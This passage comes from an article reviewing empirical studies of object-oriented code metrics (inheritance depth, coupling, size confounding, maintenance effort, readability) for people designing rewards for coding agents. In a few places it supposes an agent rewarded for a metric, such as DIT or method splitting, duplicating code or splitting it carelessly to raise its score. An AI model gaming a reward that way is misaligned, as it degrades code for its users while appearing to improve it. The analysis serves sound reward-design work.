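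Line counts can also differ between tools. In the 22 projects, the counts from JHawk and Understand had loadings of 0.95 and 0.99 on size, but Designite's had a loading of only 0.39. Anyone controlling for code size while studying another metric has to check how the tool counts lines.

### Experiments on inheritance depth

To test whether inheritance depth causes difficulty, researchers write versions of one program with different amounts of inheritance and give people the same task on each.

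*Evaluating inheritance depth on the maintainability of object-oriented software* (Daly, Brooks, Miller and colleagues, 1996) compared programs with three levels of inheritance to "flat" versions without inheritance, made by copying the inherited code into each class. The participants were 31 students and recent graduates without object-oriented experience, according to *A Review of Experimental Investigations into Object-Oriented Technology* (Deligiannis, Shepperd and colleagues, 2002). Participants added a class to small C++ databases for a university and a library, each under 400 lines long. They were significantly faster with three levels of inheritance than with none, and a replication with more experienced people had the same result. On a larger program with five levels, participants took longer on average than on the flat version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

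Two replications found no such benefit from three levels. Cartwright (1998) gave ten students a similar task, and those with the version without inheritance needed 40% less time. This is weak evidence because each group had only five people. Deligiannis and colleagues also note that the two least experienced students both had the version with inheritance.

Harrison, Counsell and Nithi (2000), in *Experimental assessment of the effect of inheritance*, tested 48 second-year students with at least 18 months of C++ experience. The students worked on paper, predicting a program's output and marking where the code would need to change. Students given a flat version, with no inheritance, understood it better than those given a version with three levels, but understanding did not differ significantly between the flat and five-level versions. The flat version was easier to modify than both of the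 others, though only at the lenient 10% significance level. Harrison and colleagues concluded that a system's size and functionality affect understanding more than the amount of inheritance does.

*A Controlled Experiment on Inheritance Depth as a Cost Factor* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 2003) reports the largest of these experiments. It tested 57 graduate and 58 undergraduate students on a Java program that displays stock prices, written in versions with zero, three and five levels of inheritance. Unlike Daly's participants, everyone received a class diagram. Flattening the hierarchy roughly doubled the code, from about 1,200 lines in the five-level version to about 2,470 in the flat one.

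The graduates first had to convert two-digit years to four digits. The flat group got everything right, the three-level group scored 90%, and the five-level group scored 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The five-level version had only half as many places to change. Prechelt and colleagues suspect that some students didn't search the text for the relevant call and missed places in the more complicated hierarchy.

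All the students then added two new displays to the program. The graduates did both significantly faster in the flat version, and their times differed little between the three-level and five-level versions. The undergraduates were timed separately on each display. Those with the five-level version took the longest to add the first display but the least time to add the second, because they could copy the class they had just written and change its superclass. Some of the weaker students in the five-level group had dropped out by then, which exaggerates the advantage, but the reason for it is clear from the code.

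### Reading more and writing less

To find out why the experiments disagreed, Prechelt and colleagues counted how many methods a person would need to understand for each task, and how many that person would then need to copy or modify. The table gives their counts for the tasks that added a class. For Prechelt's program, it covers the first new display.

| Program | Levels | Methods to understand | Methods to copy or modify |
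|---|---|---|---|
| Daly's university database | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| | 3 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Daly's larger version | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Prechelt's stock program | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| | 5 | 17 | 5 |

In every program, inheritance meant more reading and less writing. The researchers then combined their results with Daly's and Cartwright's to get average times for 16 groups of participants, and tested how well different quantities explained those averages.

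| Quantities in the model | Variance in average time explained |
|---|---|
| Inheritance depth | 10% |
| Moves up or down the hierarchy | 55% |
| Methods to understand | 84% |
| Methods to understand, plus depth | 85% |
| Methods to understand, with separate rates for more and less experienced groups | 94% |

The number of methods to understand predicted time better than inheritance depth did. Each method added about 6.9 minutes to a base of 28 minutes. Depth alone had no statistically significant relation to time, and adding it to the method count improved the model by only one percentage point. In the combined model, each extra level of depth was associated with 3.3 fewer minutes for the same number of methods, but this effect was not significant either.

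The 84% figure probably overstates how much the method count explains about inheritance. Prechelt's program required people to understand 13 to 17 methods and Daly's only 3 to 7, so much of the fit may reflect that a bigger program takes longer. For Daly's university database, the model predicts that the three-level version will take about 14 minutes longer than the flat one, because there are two more methods to understand, but Daly's participants were faster with three levels. They had only half as much code to copy or modify, and in such a small program that may have mattered more than the extra reading.

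The amount of writing doesn't explain everything either, because Daly's five-level version saved participants even more writing and still took longer on average. According to Deligiannis and colleagues, Daly's team thought participants had trouble searching the deeper hierarchy, and found that participants disagreed about which class the new one should inherit from. A diagram might have helped, but missing documentation can't be the whole reason, because Prechelt's participants had a diagram and were still no faster with inheritance on most tasks.

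All these experiments used artificial flat versions, which is a weakness. Deligiannis and colleagues point out that a designer who wanted to avoid inheritance would be unlikely to copy every inherited method into every class. A more common alternative is composition, where an object holds another object and calls its methods, as `Account` does with `Log`. The experiments compared inheritance with duplication, so they provide little evidence about how inheritance compares with composition.

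Experiments on coupling are harder to find. The closest in the review is a 2001 study by Lionel Briand and colleagues, in which 33 students worked with good and deliberately degraded versions of design documents. The degraded versions had more coupling and more inappropriate inheritance. Students understood the good designs more accurately and found more of the places a change would affect. But the versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from lower coupling.

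### The right direction for DIT

A reward needs a sign. The trainer has to decide whether the agent should make hierarchies shallower or deeper, and these experiments do not support either as a general rule. Suppose a penalty on DIT leads an agent to rewrite the student account like this:

```
class StudentChecking(Account):
    def withdraw(self, x):
        if x <= 50 and x <= self.balance + 100:
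            super().withdraw(x)
```

The program behaves as before. The DIT of `StudentChecking` has fallen from 2 to 1, and understanding a withdrawal now takes reading three methods instead of four. But the overdraft limit of 100 appears in two places, so a developer has to find and change both if the bank raises it for everyone. Raising the limit only for students is easier in the new version, because the student rule no longer depends on `Checking`.

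A fixed target depth would not solve this. Three levels gave the best results in Daly's experiment, but the later studies did not reproduce that result. A target of three would also reward an agent for adding levels to programs that need none.

The number of methods someone must understand is a more promising measure, but it depends on the task as well as the code. Prechelt and colleagues had two people count it by hand for known tasks, with a third to settle disagreements, and they warn that it usually can't be calculated in advance. To use it as a reward, a trainer would first have to choose which future changes the code should make easy.

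## Predicting defects once code size is held fixed

In the inheritance experiments, researchers timed people on assigned tasks. Most researchers who study code metrics instead use defect records to check whether faulty classes had unusual metric values. The main difficulty is size confounding, since long classes tend to have both higher metric values and more defects.

### An early success

Basili, Briand and Melo reported one of the first clear successes for the Chidamber–Kemerer metrics in *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (1995; journal version 1996). Eight teams of graduate students each wrote a C++ system for the same imaginary video rental business. Experienced professionals then tested the systems, and the researchers recorded which of the 180 classes had a defect.

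They analyzed the classes with logistic regression, which fits the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x

where p is the probability that a class has a defect and x is the value of a metric. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a defect. Raising x by one multiplies the odds by e to the power of β₁.

Basili and colleagues first tested each metric separately. Classes with a higher DIT, CBO or RFC were significantly more likely to have a defect, while classes with more children (NOC) were less likely to have one. WMC, which they counted as the number of methods, narrowly missed significance at the 5% level across all classes but was clearly significant among new or heavily modified classes. They concluded that several of the metrics were useful early predictors of defects, and better than traditional code metrics. But these single-metric regressions did not control for class length.

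### Size confounding and partial correlation

*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) uses 220 imaginary classes to show why holding code size fixed matters when predicting defects.

| Classes | Coupling | Defective | Not defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | High | 91 | 19 |
| | Low | 19 | 91 |
| Large only | High | 90 | 9 |
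| | Low | 10 | 1 |
| Small only | High | 1 | 10 |
| | Low | 9 | 90 |

Over all the classes, the odds of a defect are 91 to 19 with high coupling and 19 to 91 with low coupling, an odds ratio of 22.9. Within each size group, the odds are the same whether coupling is high or low: 10 to 1 for large classes and 1 to 10 for small ones. Coupling is associated with defects overall only because 99 of the 110 large classes have high coupling, compared with 11 of the 110 small ones.

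Real metrics and real sizes take many values, so researchers usually can't sort classes into two neat groups. They can use a partial correlation instead. Let M be the metric, D the number of defects and S the size. Then the correlation between M and D with S held fixed is

r(M, D | S) = (r_MD − r_MS × r_SD) / √((1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_SD²))

The product r_MS × r_SD is the correlation that M and D would have if size were the only thing connecting them. The formula subtracts this product and rescales what is left. You get the same answer if you fit one straight line to predict M from S and another to predict D from S, then correlate the two sets of errors.

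Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.50 with defects and 0.90 with size, and size has a correlation of 0.55 with defects. The partial correlation between the metric and defects, controlling for size, has a numerator of 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.005 and a denominator of about 0.364, so it is about 0.01. The metric therefore adds almost nothing to a line count for predicting defects. If its correlation with size were 0.60, the partial correlation would be about 0.25.

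The small denominator also makes the partial correlation sensitive to small changes in the raw correlations. If the correlation between the metric and defects rose from 0.50 to 0.55, a change that sampling error could easily produce, the partial correlation would rise from 0.01 to 0.15. When a metric is this strongly correlated with size, it takes a lot of data to tell whether the metric helps predict defects beyond what size already predicts.

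### Two telecommunications systems

El Emam and colleagues then analyzed real code, 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework that companies were using in commercial switching software. Users had reported failures, which the developers traced to 192 defects in 70 of the classes. For each metric, the researchers fitted one logistic regression with the metric alone and another that added the class's lines of code.

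The table gives the factor by which the odds of a defect change when a metric rises by one standard deviation. El Emam and colleagues calculated WMC by adding up the cyclomatic complexity of a class's methods.

| Metric | Rank correlation with lines | Odds factor without size | Odds factor with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
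| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| DIT | 0.10 | 0.94 | not fitted |

The results for WMC, RFC and CBO resembled those of earlier studies until size was added to the model. No metric then had a statistically significant link to defects, but size did in every case. DIT had no link even without size in the model, but 98 of the 174 classes had no superclass, so a link would have been hard to detect. Controlling for each class's main developer, where the records allowed it, did not change the conclusions.

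This is good evidence that earlier studies overestimated the metrics, but much weaker evidence that the metrics add nothing. For WMC, the published coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.9 for the odds factor with size in the model, which still includes the original estimate of 1.74. For CBO, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes the original 1.39. The 70 defective classes were too few to separate a metric's effect from that of size with any precision. El Emam and colleagues cautioned that their results did not settle the question.

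They also reanalyzed another team's data on 32 C++ classes and found that several design metrics, such as the number of states and events in a class's design, still predicted defects with size held fixed.

A month later, much the same team reported on a second C++ telecommunications system in *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999), which included size in its model from the start. Four of the 24 metrics, including CBO, were significantly linked to defects, when about one would be expected by chance. The system had only 85 classes, 31 of them with defects, so the two studies together don't settle whether CBO predicts defects once size is held fixed.

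### Whether size is a confounder

After El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) published the study of the 174 classes in a journal, Evanco (2003) objected in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* that size is not a confounder. A confounder must causally precede the metric, he argued, but developers cannot measure size any earlier than they can measure many of the object-oriented metrics. He added that including both size and the metrics in a model of defects can make the model internally inconsistent. El Emam's team does not appear to have published a reply.

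The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be measured before its cause. A class's job is usually set before its code is written. A class that has to handle forty kinds of transaction will need more lines, methods and links than one that handles two, and it will offer more opportunities for mistakes. The job is therefore the confounder, and line count is a rough proxy for it.

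Evanco does have a point about the line count itself. Developers don't settle on a length and then pick a structure to fill it. The structure they pick helps to determine the length, and then size is a mediator, a step through which structure affects defects:

- If size is a confounder, it affects both the metric and the defects. Holding it fixed removes a false link.
- If size is a mediator, the metric affects size and size affects defects. Holding it fixed removes part of a real effect.

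The partial correlation is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right without knowing how the code came about.

Removing the five levels of inheritance from Prechelt's stock-price program by copying code roughly doubled its length. If each copy brings its own defects, a researcher who compares only programs of equal length will miss those defects, even though lowering DIT caused them.

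### What an agent's trainer needs to know

A coding agent chooses the structure and length of its code together, so its trainer should measure the total effect of rewarding a metric, including any effect on length, rather than hold the line count fixed.

The trainer does need to hold the task fixed. The kind of training described earlier does this automatically, because it compares several attempts at the same task. If one attempt takes 40 lines and another takes 90, the difference comes from the agent's choices, not the task.

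Studies of existing classes can't measure this total effect, because the classes do different jobs. A raw correlation between a metric and defects partly reflects the difficulty of those jobs. Holding the line count fixed excludes any effect that works through length, so the correlation shows only whether the metric gives a trainer information that the line count doesn't. Basili's eight teams all built the same system, which is the right setup, but eight systems are too few for a useful comparison, and the researchers compared individual classes instead.

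### How much of the link runs through size

Mediation analysis splits the link between a metric and defects into an indirect effect, which runs through size, and a direct effect, which remains when size is held fixed. In 2014, Yuming Zhou and colleagues applied it to six open-source systems and found that, for most metrics, a significant part of the link ran through size. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) criticizes their test for assuming that estimates of the indirect effect follow a normal distribution, which they often don't. The 2021 study avoided this assumption by repeating each calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data.

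Tahir and colleagues studied 23 Java systems with about 11,400 classes and measured size as the logarithm of lines of code. They dropped DIT because it did not significantly explain the number of defects. The table shows the indirect effect as a share of the total effect for two of the larger systems, Eclipse Mylyn and Apache Xerces. Fan-out is the number of classes that a class uses, and fan-in is the number that use it.

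| Metric | Mylyn: share through size | Mylyn: direct effect significant? | Xerces: share through size | Xerces: direct effect significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 114% | No | 87% | No |
| RFC | 102% | No | 65% | Yes |
| CBO | 78% | Yes | 62% | Yes |
| Fan-in | 77% | No | 70% | Yes |
| Fan-out | 54% | Yes | 62% | Yes |

A share above 100% means the direct effect was slightly negative. In both systems, size accounted for more than half of every metric's association with defects. WMC's direct effect was not statistically significant.

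Across all 23 systems, Tahir and colleagues counted size as a mediator only where a metric's direct and indirect effects on defects were both significant. That excludes cases such as RFC in Mylyn, where size accounts for the whole link. Their counts are therefore better read as the minimum number of systems in which a metric still had a significant link to the number of defects after controlling for size. That minimum is 13 systems for CBO, 10 for fan-out and 2 for WMC. They conclude from these counts that CBO is the metric most exposed to the effect of size, but because the counts require a significant direct effect, they are better evidence that CBO often carries information beyond size.

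When the outcome was only whether a class had any defects, the count for CBO was again 13, but the count for fan-out fell to 5. Fan-out's extra information may therefore be more useful for predicting how many defects a defective class has than for predicting which classes are defective.

They also tested whether the strength of a metric's association with defects depends on class size. It did in 10 systems for RFC and in 10 for fan-out. In Mylyn and Xerces, each additional outgoing link was associated with a smaller proportional increase in defects in long classes than in short ones. A single partial correlation averages over such differences.

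The systems varied even more. The rank correlation between lines of code and the number of defects was 0.48 in one industrial system, TermoProjekt, but 0.02 in another, Redaktor, so in some projects even size doesn't help find defects.

### Evidence for the metrics, and for plain line counts

Contrary to the first telecommunications study, Subramanyam and Krishnan (2003), in *Empirical analysis of CK metrics for object-oriented design complexity*, found that a subset of the Chidamber–Kemerer metrics was significantly linked to defects in industrial C++ and Java code, even with size held fixed. The evidence for WMC and CBO, however, came only from the C++ classes.

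Studies of DIT have found effects in opposite directions. According to El Emam and colleagues, one group of researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in DIT multiplied the odds of a defect by 2.3 in student code but by 0.57 in an industrial system. The industrial designers had deliberately put most of the functionality near the top of the hierarchy, so the deep classes had little in them to go wrong. The relation between DIT and defects may also be curved. Glasberg, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *Validating Object-oriented Design Metrics*, found a quadratic relation in a commercial Java application. A model that assumes defects steadily rise or fall with DIT can miss a curve, and a reward that always favors shallower classes makes the same assumption.

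In a 2005 study of the Mozilla web browser and e-mail suite, Tibor Gyimóthy and colleagues found that lines of code predicted defects well and were easier to collect than most other metrics.

In 2018, Yuming Zhou and colleagues surveyed 72 studies of cross-project defect prediction, in which a model learns from the defect records of some projects and predicts defects in others. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zhou's team compared the published models with ManualDown, a method that just ranks modules from longest to shortest. ManualDown matched or beat most of the models.

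That result counts against the elaborate models, but it does not show that code structure is irrelevant. A model can do badly on a new project because it was trained on data from other projects, even if some of its metrics are informative. Long modules also take longer to inspect, so inspecting them first may uncover many defects per module but few per hour.

### Size control in software built around language models

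In July 2026, Xu and colleagues applied the same kind of control to a new type of program, applications that call a large language model as they run. Their unit of analysis was a component, usually a class that combines a prompt with tools the model can use. After filtering, they had 118 components from 18 open-source repositories, with a median length of 200 lines.

They took three outcomes from each component's change history:

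- how many of its elements developers had fixed at least twice
- in how many different months developers had changed it
- how many different people had changed it.

Only the count of repeated fixes comes close to measuring defects. The other two reflect how much attention a component got, and a component may get a lot of attention because it is hard to maintain or because it is popular.

Xu and colleagues calculated the partial rank correlation of 52 metrics with each outcome, holding the logarithm of code size fixed. Ten metrics correlated significantly with all three outcomes, which required a correlation of at least 0.18 with each. Seven of the ten were new metrics designed for this kind of software, such as the number of places where the code calls the language model. The other three were RFC and two Halstead measures.

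| Metric | Repeated fixes | Months with changes | Authors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Halstead volume | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DIT | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| CBO | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Before size was controlled for, cyclomatic complexity had an average correlation of 0.39 with the outcomes, and RFC had 0.49. Afterward, cyclomatic complexity lost nearly all of its correlation, while RFC kept about 60%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that cyclomatic complexity counts branches, which accumulate as code gets longer, while two components of the same length can have an RFC of 5 or 30 depending on how their designers divided the work.

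The average correlation of 0.06 understates how well cyclomatic complexity predicted defects. Its correlation with repeated fixes was 0.19, just above the threshold, but the other two outcomes lowered the average. With over 150 tests, a single result that close to the threshold is weak evidence of a relationship, but it doesn't support the claim that branches are irrelevant to defects either.

Halstead volume is mostly a measure of length, yet it still correlated significantly with every outcome after lines of code were controlled for. The line count evidently did not capture everything that size contributes, so some of RFC's remaining 0.30 could also come from size.

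The effective sample is also smaller than 118, because up to 17 components came from a single repository, and a busy repository raises the number of authors and active months for all its components at once. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 20 components from six other repositories, where cyclomatic complexity had a negative partial correlation and RFC had one of only 0.08. With so few components, the 95% interval for RFC runs from about −0.4 to 0.5, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier 0.30. Even the best of the new metrics, at 0.44, fell just short of the roughly 0.46 needed for significance in a sample of 20.

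Cyclomatic complexity probably did worse in this study because of the kind of software tested. Much of what these applications do depends on instructions in their prompts, such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask for clarification". Each such instruction works as a branch, but an analyzer that reads only code doesn't count it. Xu and colleagues measured the share of a prompt's instructions that contained a condition, and its average partial correlation was 0.27. In ordinary software, the decisions are in the code, so a branch count may do better there than the 0.06 in this study.

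## Predicting maintenance effort and ease of reading

Much of a maintainer's time goes into work other than fixing defects, such as adding a reporting feature, moving to a new platform or figuring out what the code does before changing it. If branches or coupling slow this work, a metric that measures them could be worth rewarding even if it doesn't predict defects. Researchers have compared metrics with developers' hours, records of changes and how well people understand code. Their results differ, partly because these outcomes are only loosely related.

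### Hours, revisions and changed lines

Time is the most direct measure of maintenance effort, but few projects record how long developers spend on each file. Version-control systems record every change, so most researchers instead use either the number of revisions (how many times developers changed a piece of code) or churn (how many lines they added, deleted or modified).

*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, compared two substitutes for maintenance effort, churn and number of revisions, with the time professional developers spent on each file, as recorded by a plug-in. Across 375 cases of a developer modifying a file, time had a rank correlation of 0.59 with churn and 0.47 with revisions. The paper also cites an earlier study by El Emam of 98 bug fixes in a C program, where the correlation with churn was only 0.36. The lower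 figure makes sense, because a bug that takes days to find may need only a one-line fix.

The same change record can also support opposite conclusions about which method needs more maintenance. *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Checkstyle, an open-source Java tool. Developers revised one method 18 times, changing 1,983 characters in total, and another three times, changing 428. The first method needed more maintenance in total, but the second needed more per revision, at 143 characters against 110.

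As in the study of applications built around language models, these counts don't separate difficult code from popular code. Developers may also leave a confusing method alone because they are afraid to break it.

### Professionals working on four versions of one system

Sjøberg and colleagues used four Java web systems that different companies had built to the same specification. They hired six developers from firms in the Czech Republic and Poland, and each developer did the same three maintenance tasks on two of the systems. One developer did not finish the second round, which left 11 developer-system pairings and about 189 recorded hours.

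The researchers tested 12 code smells, patterns that programmers take as signs of bad design. Some smells are closely related to the classic metrics. A God Class, for example, controls too much of a program's work, and tools can detect it partly from a high WMC. The table shows how much of the variation in time per file different models explained, after adjusting for the number of variables in each.

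| Variables in the model | Variation in time explained |
|---|---|
| Developer, system and round | 15% |
| With the 12 smells added | 36% |
| With file size instead of the smells | 38% |
| With smells and file size | 42% |
| With file size and number of revisions | 58% |
| With smells, file size and revisions | 58% |

File size alone explained slightly more than all 12 smells together. With both size and revisions in the model, no smell was significantly associated with more time. One smell, a subclass that makes little use of what it inherits, was associated with less time. That result would not be significant after correcting for testing 12 smells, and 17 of the smell's 26 occurrences were in a single system.

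Holding the number of revisions fixed is questionable. Sjøberg and colleagues used that number as a sign of how well the developer had done the work. But if a confusing file makes a developer try three times, the extra revisions are part of the effort caused by the confusion, and holding them fixed hides that effort. Other researchers even use revisions as their measure of effort. Holding only file size fixed is therefore a fairer test of the smells, and in that comparison they raised the explained variation slightly, from 38% to 42%.

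*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, also finds that smells have no consistent effect on directly measured effort once researchers account for confounding factors.

*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared the same four systems as wholes. The Maintainability Index, structural metrics and two code smells did not all rank the same system as the most maintainable. Only system size and low cohesion were strongly associated with more maintenance effort.

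All four systems did the same job, so comparing them comes close to what a trainer needs. Developers spent an average of 28.4 hours on the longest system (26,679 lines) and 11.5 hours on the shortest (4,983 lines). But the shortest system had much of its functionality in a few large files and the most God Classes per line of code, so a reward based on a program's worst file could have ranked it last.

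The 2012 study covered only four systems, however, so chance could explain much of its result. Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner note in *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* that lines of code correlated perfectly with hours in that study but only at 0.4 with changed lines. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a metric unrelated to effort would match the ranking perfectly one time in 24. The researchers in the 2012 study tested several metrics, which makes it more likely that at least one would match by chance.

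Rajiv Banker and colleagues found a larger role for complexity in a 1993 study of maintenance projects on COBOL software at a commercial bank. They estimated that high complexity accounted for about a quarter of maintenance costs. Two of their three complexity measures were the sizes of modules and procedures, and the third was based on the use of `GOTO` statements, which jump to another part of the program. The result is good evidence that how code is divided and how it branches affect cost, but it does not show that cyclomatic complexity predicts cost better than size alone.

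### The argument that only size matters

In 2017, Joseph Gil and Gal Lalouche asked why some metrics predict outcomes better than others, and tested 26 of them, including the Chidamber–Kemerer metrics, on Java code.

Gil and Lalouche found that the more strongly a metric correlated with code size, the more strongly it correlated with outcomes such as the number of changes. A metric with useful information of its own should correlate with the outcome much more strongly than other metrics with a similar correlation to size, but the relationship was close to linear, with R² values as high as 0.97. Gil and Lalouche also found that the metrics lost most of their predictive power after controlling for size, and concluded that size was the only valid metric.

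That is strong evidence that size explains most of the differences between metrics. It doesn't prove that every metric is uninformative once size is accounted for, because a metric slightly above the line can still help. Another limitation is that the unit of analysis was the file, and adding up many functions makes almost every count follow size.

Gregor and colleagues got a more negative result, with lines of code as unreliable a predictor as the other metrics they tested. They compared inheritance, coupling and duplication metrics with the number of lines developers revised in each maintenance change, using three open-source Java projects with more than a million lines in total. Over each project's whole history, most correlations were within 0.3 of zero. The strongest was −0.45, for bug fixes in the Spring Framework, where classes whose methods many other classes used tended to need smaller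 fixes. Within single quarters, some correlations in that project ranged from −1 to +1.

Gregor and colleagues advise against using any of these metrics without first checking it on the same project and period. The swings in correlation probably overstate how much the true relations vary, because a correlation of exactly −1 or +1 is most likely when a quarter has only a few bug fixes. The study also measured the size of each change, not the total change a class needed over time. A long class that needs fifty one-line fixes is recorded as fifty small changes, so the data don't show the high total effort of maintaining it.

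### Seven metrics on single methods

Chowdhury and colleagues tested metrics on individual methods instead of files. They traced the histories of 733,577 Java methods from 47 open-source projects. To compare methods of different ages fairly, they kept only those at least two years old and counted only the changes made in each method's first two years.

They tested seven metrics:

- cyclomatic complexity
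- a related count of comparisons and the variables that control them
- the deepest level of nesting
- the variation in indentation
- fan-out, here the number of calls a method makes to other methods
- a readability score based on human ratings
- the Maintainability Index.

The four measures of maintenance were the number of revisions, total churn, lines added and the number of characters changed. When size was not controlled for, every metric correlated with maintenance in every project, but so did the number of lines.

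Chowdhury and colleagues show that dividing each metric by the number of lines, as many earlier researchers did, does not remove the effect of size. A three-line method with no branches has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 33 per 100 lines. A one-line method with a single conditional expression has a complexity of 2, or 200 per 100 lines. A 60-line method with eight decisions has a complexity of 9, or 15 per 100 lines. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions plus one, and the added one inflates the density of very short methods. As methods get longer, density therefore tends to fall, whereas raw complexity tends to rise.

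Chowdhury and colleagues used regression instead. For each project, they first predicted maintenance from the number of lines alone, then added one metric and measured how much the fit improved. All seven metrics improved it. The readability score improved the fit for the number of revisions by at least 10% in more than 80% of projects, and at least doubled it in 20%. The Maintainability Index improved the fit even more. They conclude that this refutes the claim that metrics are useless once size is accounted for.

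They are right that size is not the only factor, but the percentages may overstate the gains. Each percentage is relative to the fit from size alone, so an increase in explained variation from 2% to 4% counts as a 100% improvement. Size alone is a modest predictor at this level. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Monstrous*, Chowdhury (2024) reports that both size and cyclomatic complexity have only weak to moderate rank correlations with how much a method changes.

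The two best metrics may also do well because they measure size in another form. The Maintainability Index consists mostly of logarithms of length. If changes follow the logarithm of length more closely than length itself, adding the index will improve the fit without adding any information about structure. The readability score has a similar problem, since it falls quickly over the first ten or so lines and is almost the same for all methods longer than about 32 lines. Fan-out and cyclomatic complexity have no such curve built in, so their gains are better evidence that structure matters.

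Those two metrics also held up better when the researchers looked only at methods longer than 32 lines. Among these methods, readability improved the prediction of changed characters in only four projects. Nesting depth also became a much worse predictor, because it stops distinguishing between long methods. A method with one loop nested three levels deep scores the same as a method with five such loops, while cyclomatic complexity rises with each additional decision.

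### Why files and methods give different answers

Gil and Lalouche studied files and Chowdhury and colleagues studied methods, which explains part of their disagreement. The four made-up functions from the earlier explanation of aggregation show how both results can be right. Two have 10 lines and two have 20, and at each length one function has a complexity of 2 and the other has 6. If developers revise each function as many times as its complexity score, then complexity predicts the revisions of single functions perfectly and length doesn't predict them at all.

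Now group the functions into the same three files as before:

| File | Total lines | Total complexity | Total revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 120 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 300 | 80 | 80 |

In this example, length predicts revisions as well as complexity does. A researcher with only the file totals would find that complexity adds no predictive power beyond line count, even though only complexity affects the number of revisions.

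*Evidence is All We Need* (Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman, 2024) suggests a different reason for the poor results on files and classes: metrics vary too little among large units of code. That may be true of averages and of metrics with a ceiling, such as readability, but it isn't true of total cyclomatic complexity, which varies enormously between files.

Granularity doesn't explain the whole dispute, because even at the method level, results depend on which outcome is being predicted. In Chowdhury's 2024 study, about 20% of methods accounted for roughly 80% of changes in most of the 49 projects. Models using 17 metrics, measured when developers first added each method, found about 80% of these frequently changed methods, and about 75% of the methods they flagged belonged to that group.

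Defects were much harder to predict. In *The Repeat Offenders*, Friesen, Morton-Salmon and colleagues (2025) searched 1.25 million methods from 98 projects for those that developers had to fix more than once. These methods were longer and less readable than others from the start, but models based on 14 metrics predicted them poorly, partly because they make up only 0.04% to 6.63% of the methods in a project. A metric's average can therefore differ clearly between two groups of methods even if the metric is poor at predicting which group a particular method belongs to.

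The most relevant result for a trainer at this level is about splitting methods, which an agent could do itself. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes, 2022) recommends keeping Java methods under 24 lines and finds that splitting larger methods also reduces overall maintenance. That suggests the new pieces together need less maintenance than the original method would have. But the evidence comes from existing code, where developers presumably chose natural places to split. An agent rewarded for every split would have less reason to choose such places.

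### What readers find difficult

Changes in a repository reflect both the difficulty of the code and the demand for new features. Reading experiments avoid the effect of demand by giving people a piece of code and measuring how well they understand it.

Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 metrics with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. The metrics covered the code, its documentation and the developers' experience. None, including those designed to measure readability and complexity, captured how well people understood the code. Combining metrics helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use.

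In a 2021 study, Norman Peitek and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 programmers reading short pieces of code, and compared their brain activity, performance and ratings with 41 metrics. The metrics explained comprehension only to a limited degree. Text length was linked to attention, and the number of different symbols was linked to working memory load. If these links are real, splitting a function might help by reducing how much someone has to read at once, but could hurt by adding new names to remember.

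Cognitive complexity, which adds a penalty for nesting, has had better results. In 2020, Marvin Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined data from existing experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder. Results were mixed for whether people answered questions correctly and for physiological measures such as brain activity.

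However, a correlation with reading time is weak evidence for the nesting penalty, because longer code also takes longer to read. Chowdhury and colleagues found this problem in a 2019 experiment by John Johnson and colleagues, which had reported that developers read code faster when it followed rules such as limiting nesting. The code that broke the rules was much longer, so length could explain the difference. In 2023, Lavazza and colleagues compared cognitive complexity with older metrics and found that it was not significantly better at predicting how well people understand code.

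### Code Health and file length

CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis software, combines many signs of bad structure into a score called Code Health, which runs from 1 to 10. Some developers now show this score to coding agents as they work.

The main evidence that the score is related to maintenance comes from *Code Red*, a 2022 study by CodeScene's founder Adam Tornhill and the researcher Markus Borg. They compared files with low and high scores in 39 commercial codebases. Low-scoring files had 15 times as many defects, and resolving an issue in them took 124% more time on average.

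Those figures compare groups of files without controlling for file length. Code Health penalizes long functions, among other things, and a long file has more room for defects, so size could explain much of the 15-fold difference. Size is a less obvious explanation for the extra time per issue, because a longer file does not necessarily make each task longer. But Sjøberg and colleagues found that developers spent more time on larger files, so that comparison needs a control for size too. Without one, the results show that low scores are a useful warning, but not that the score is better than a line count.

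### When the reader is an agent

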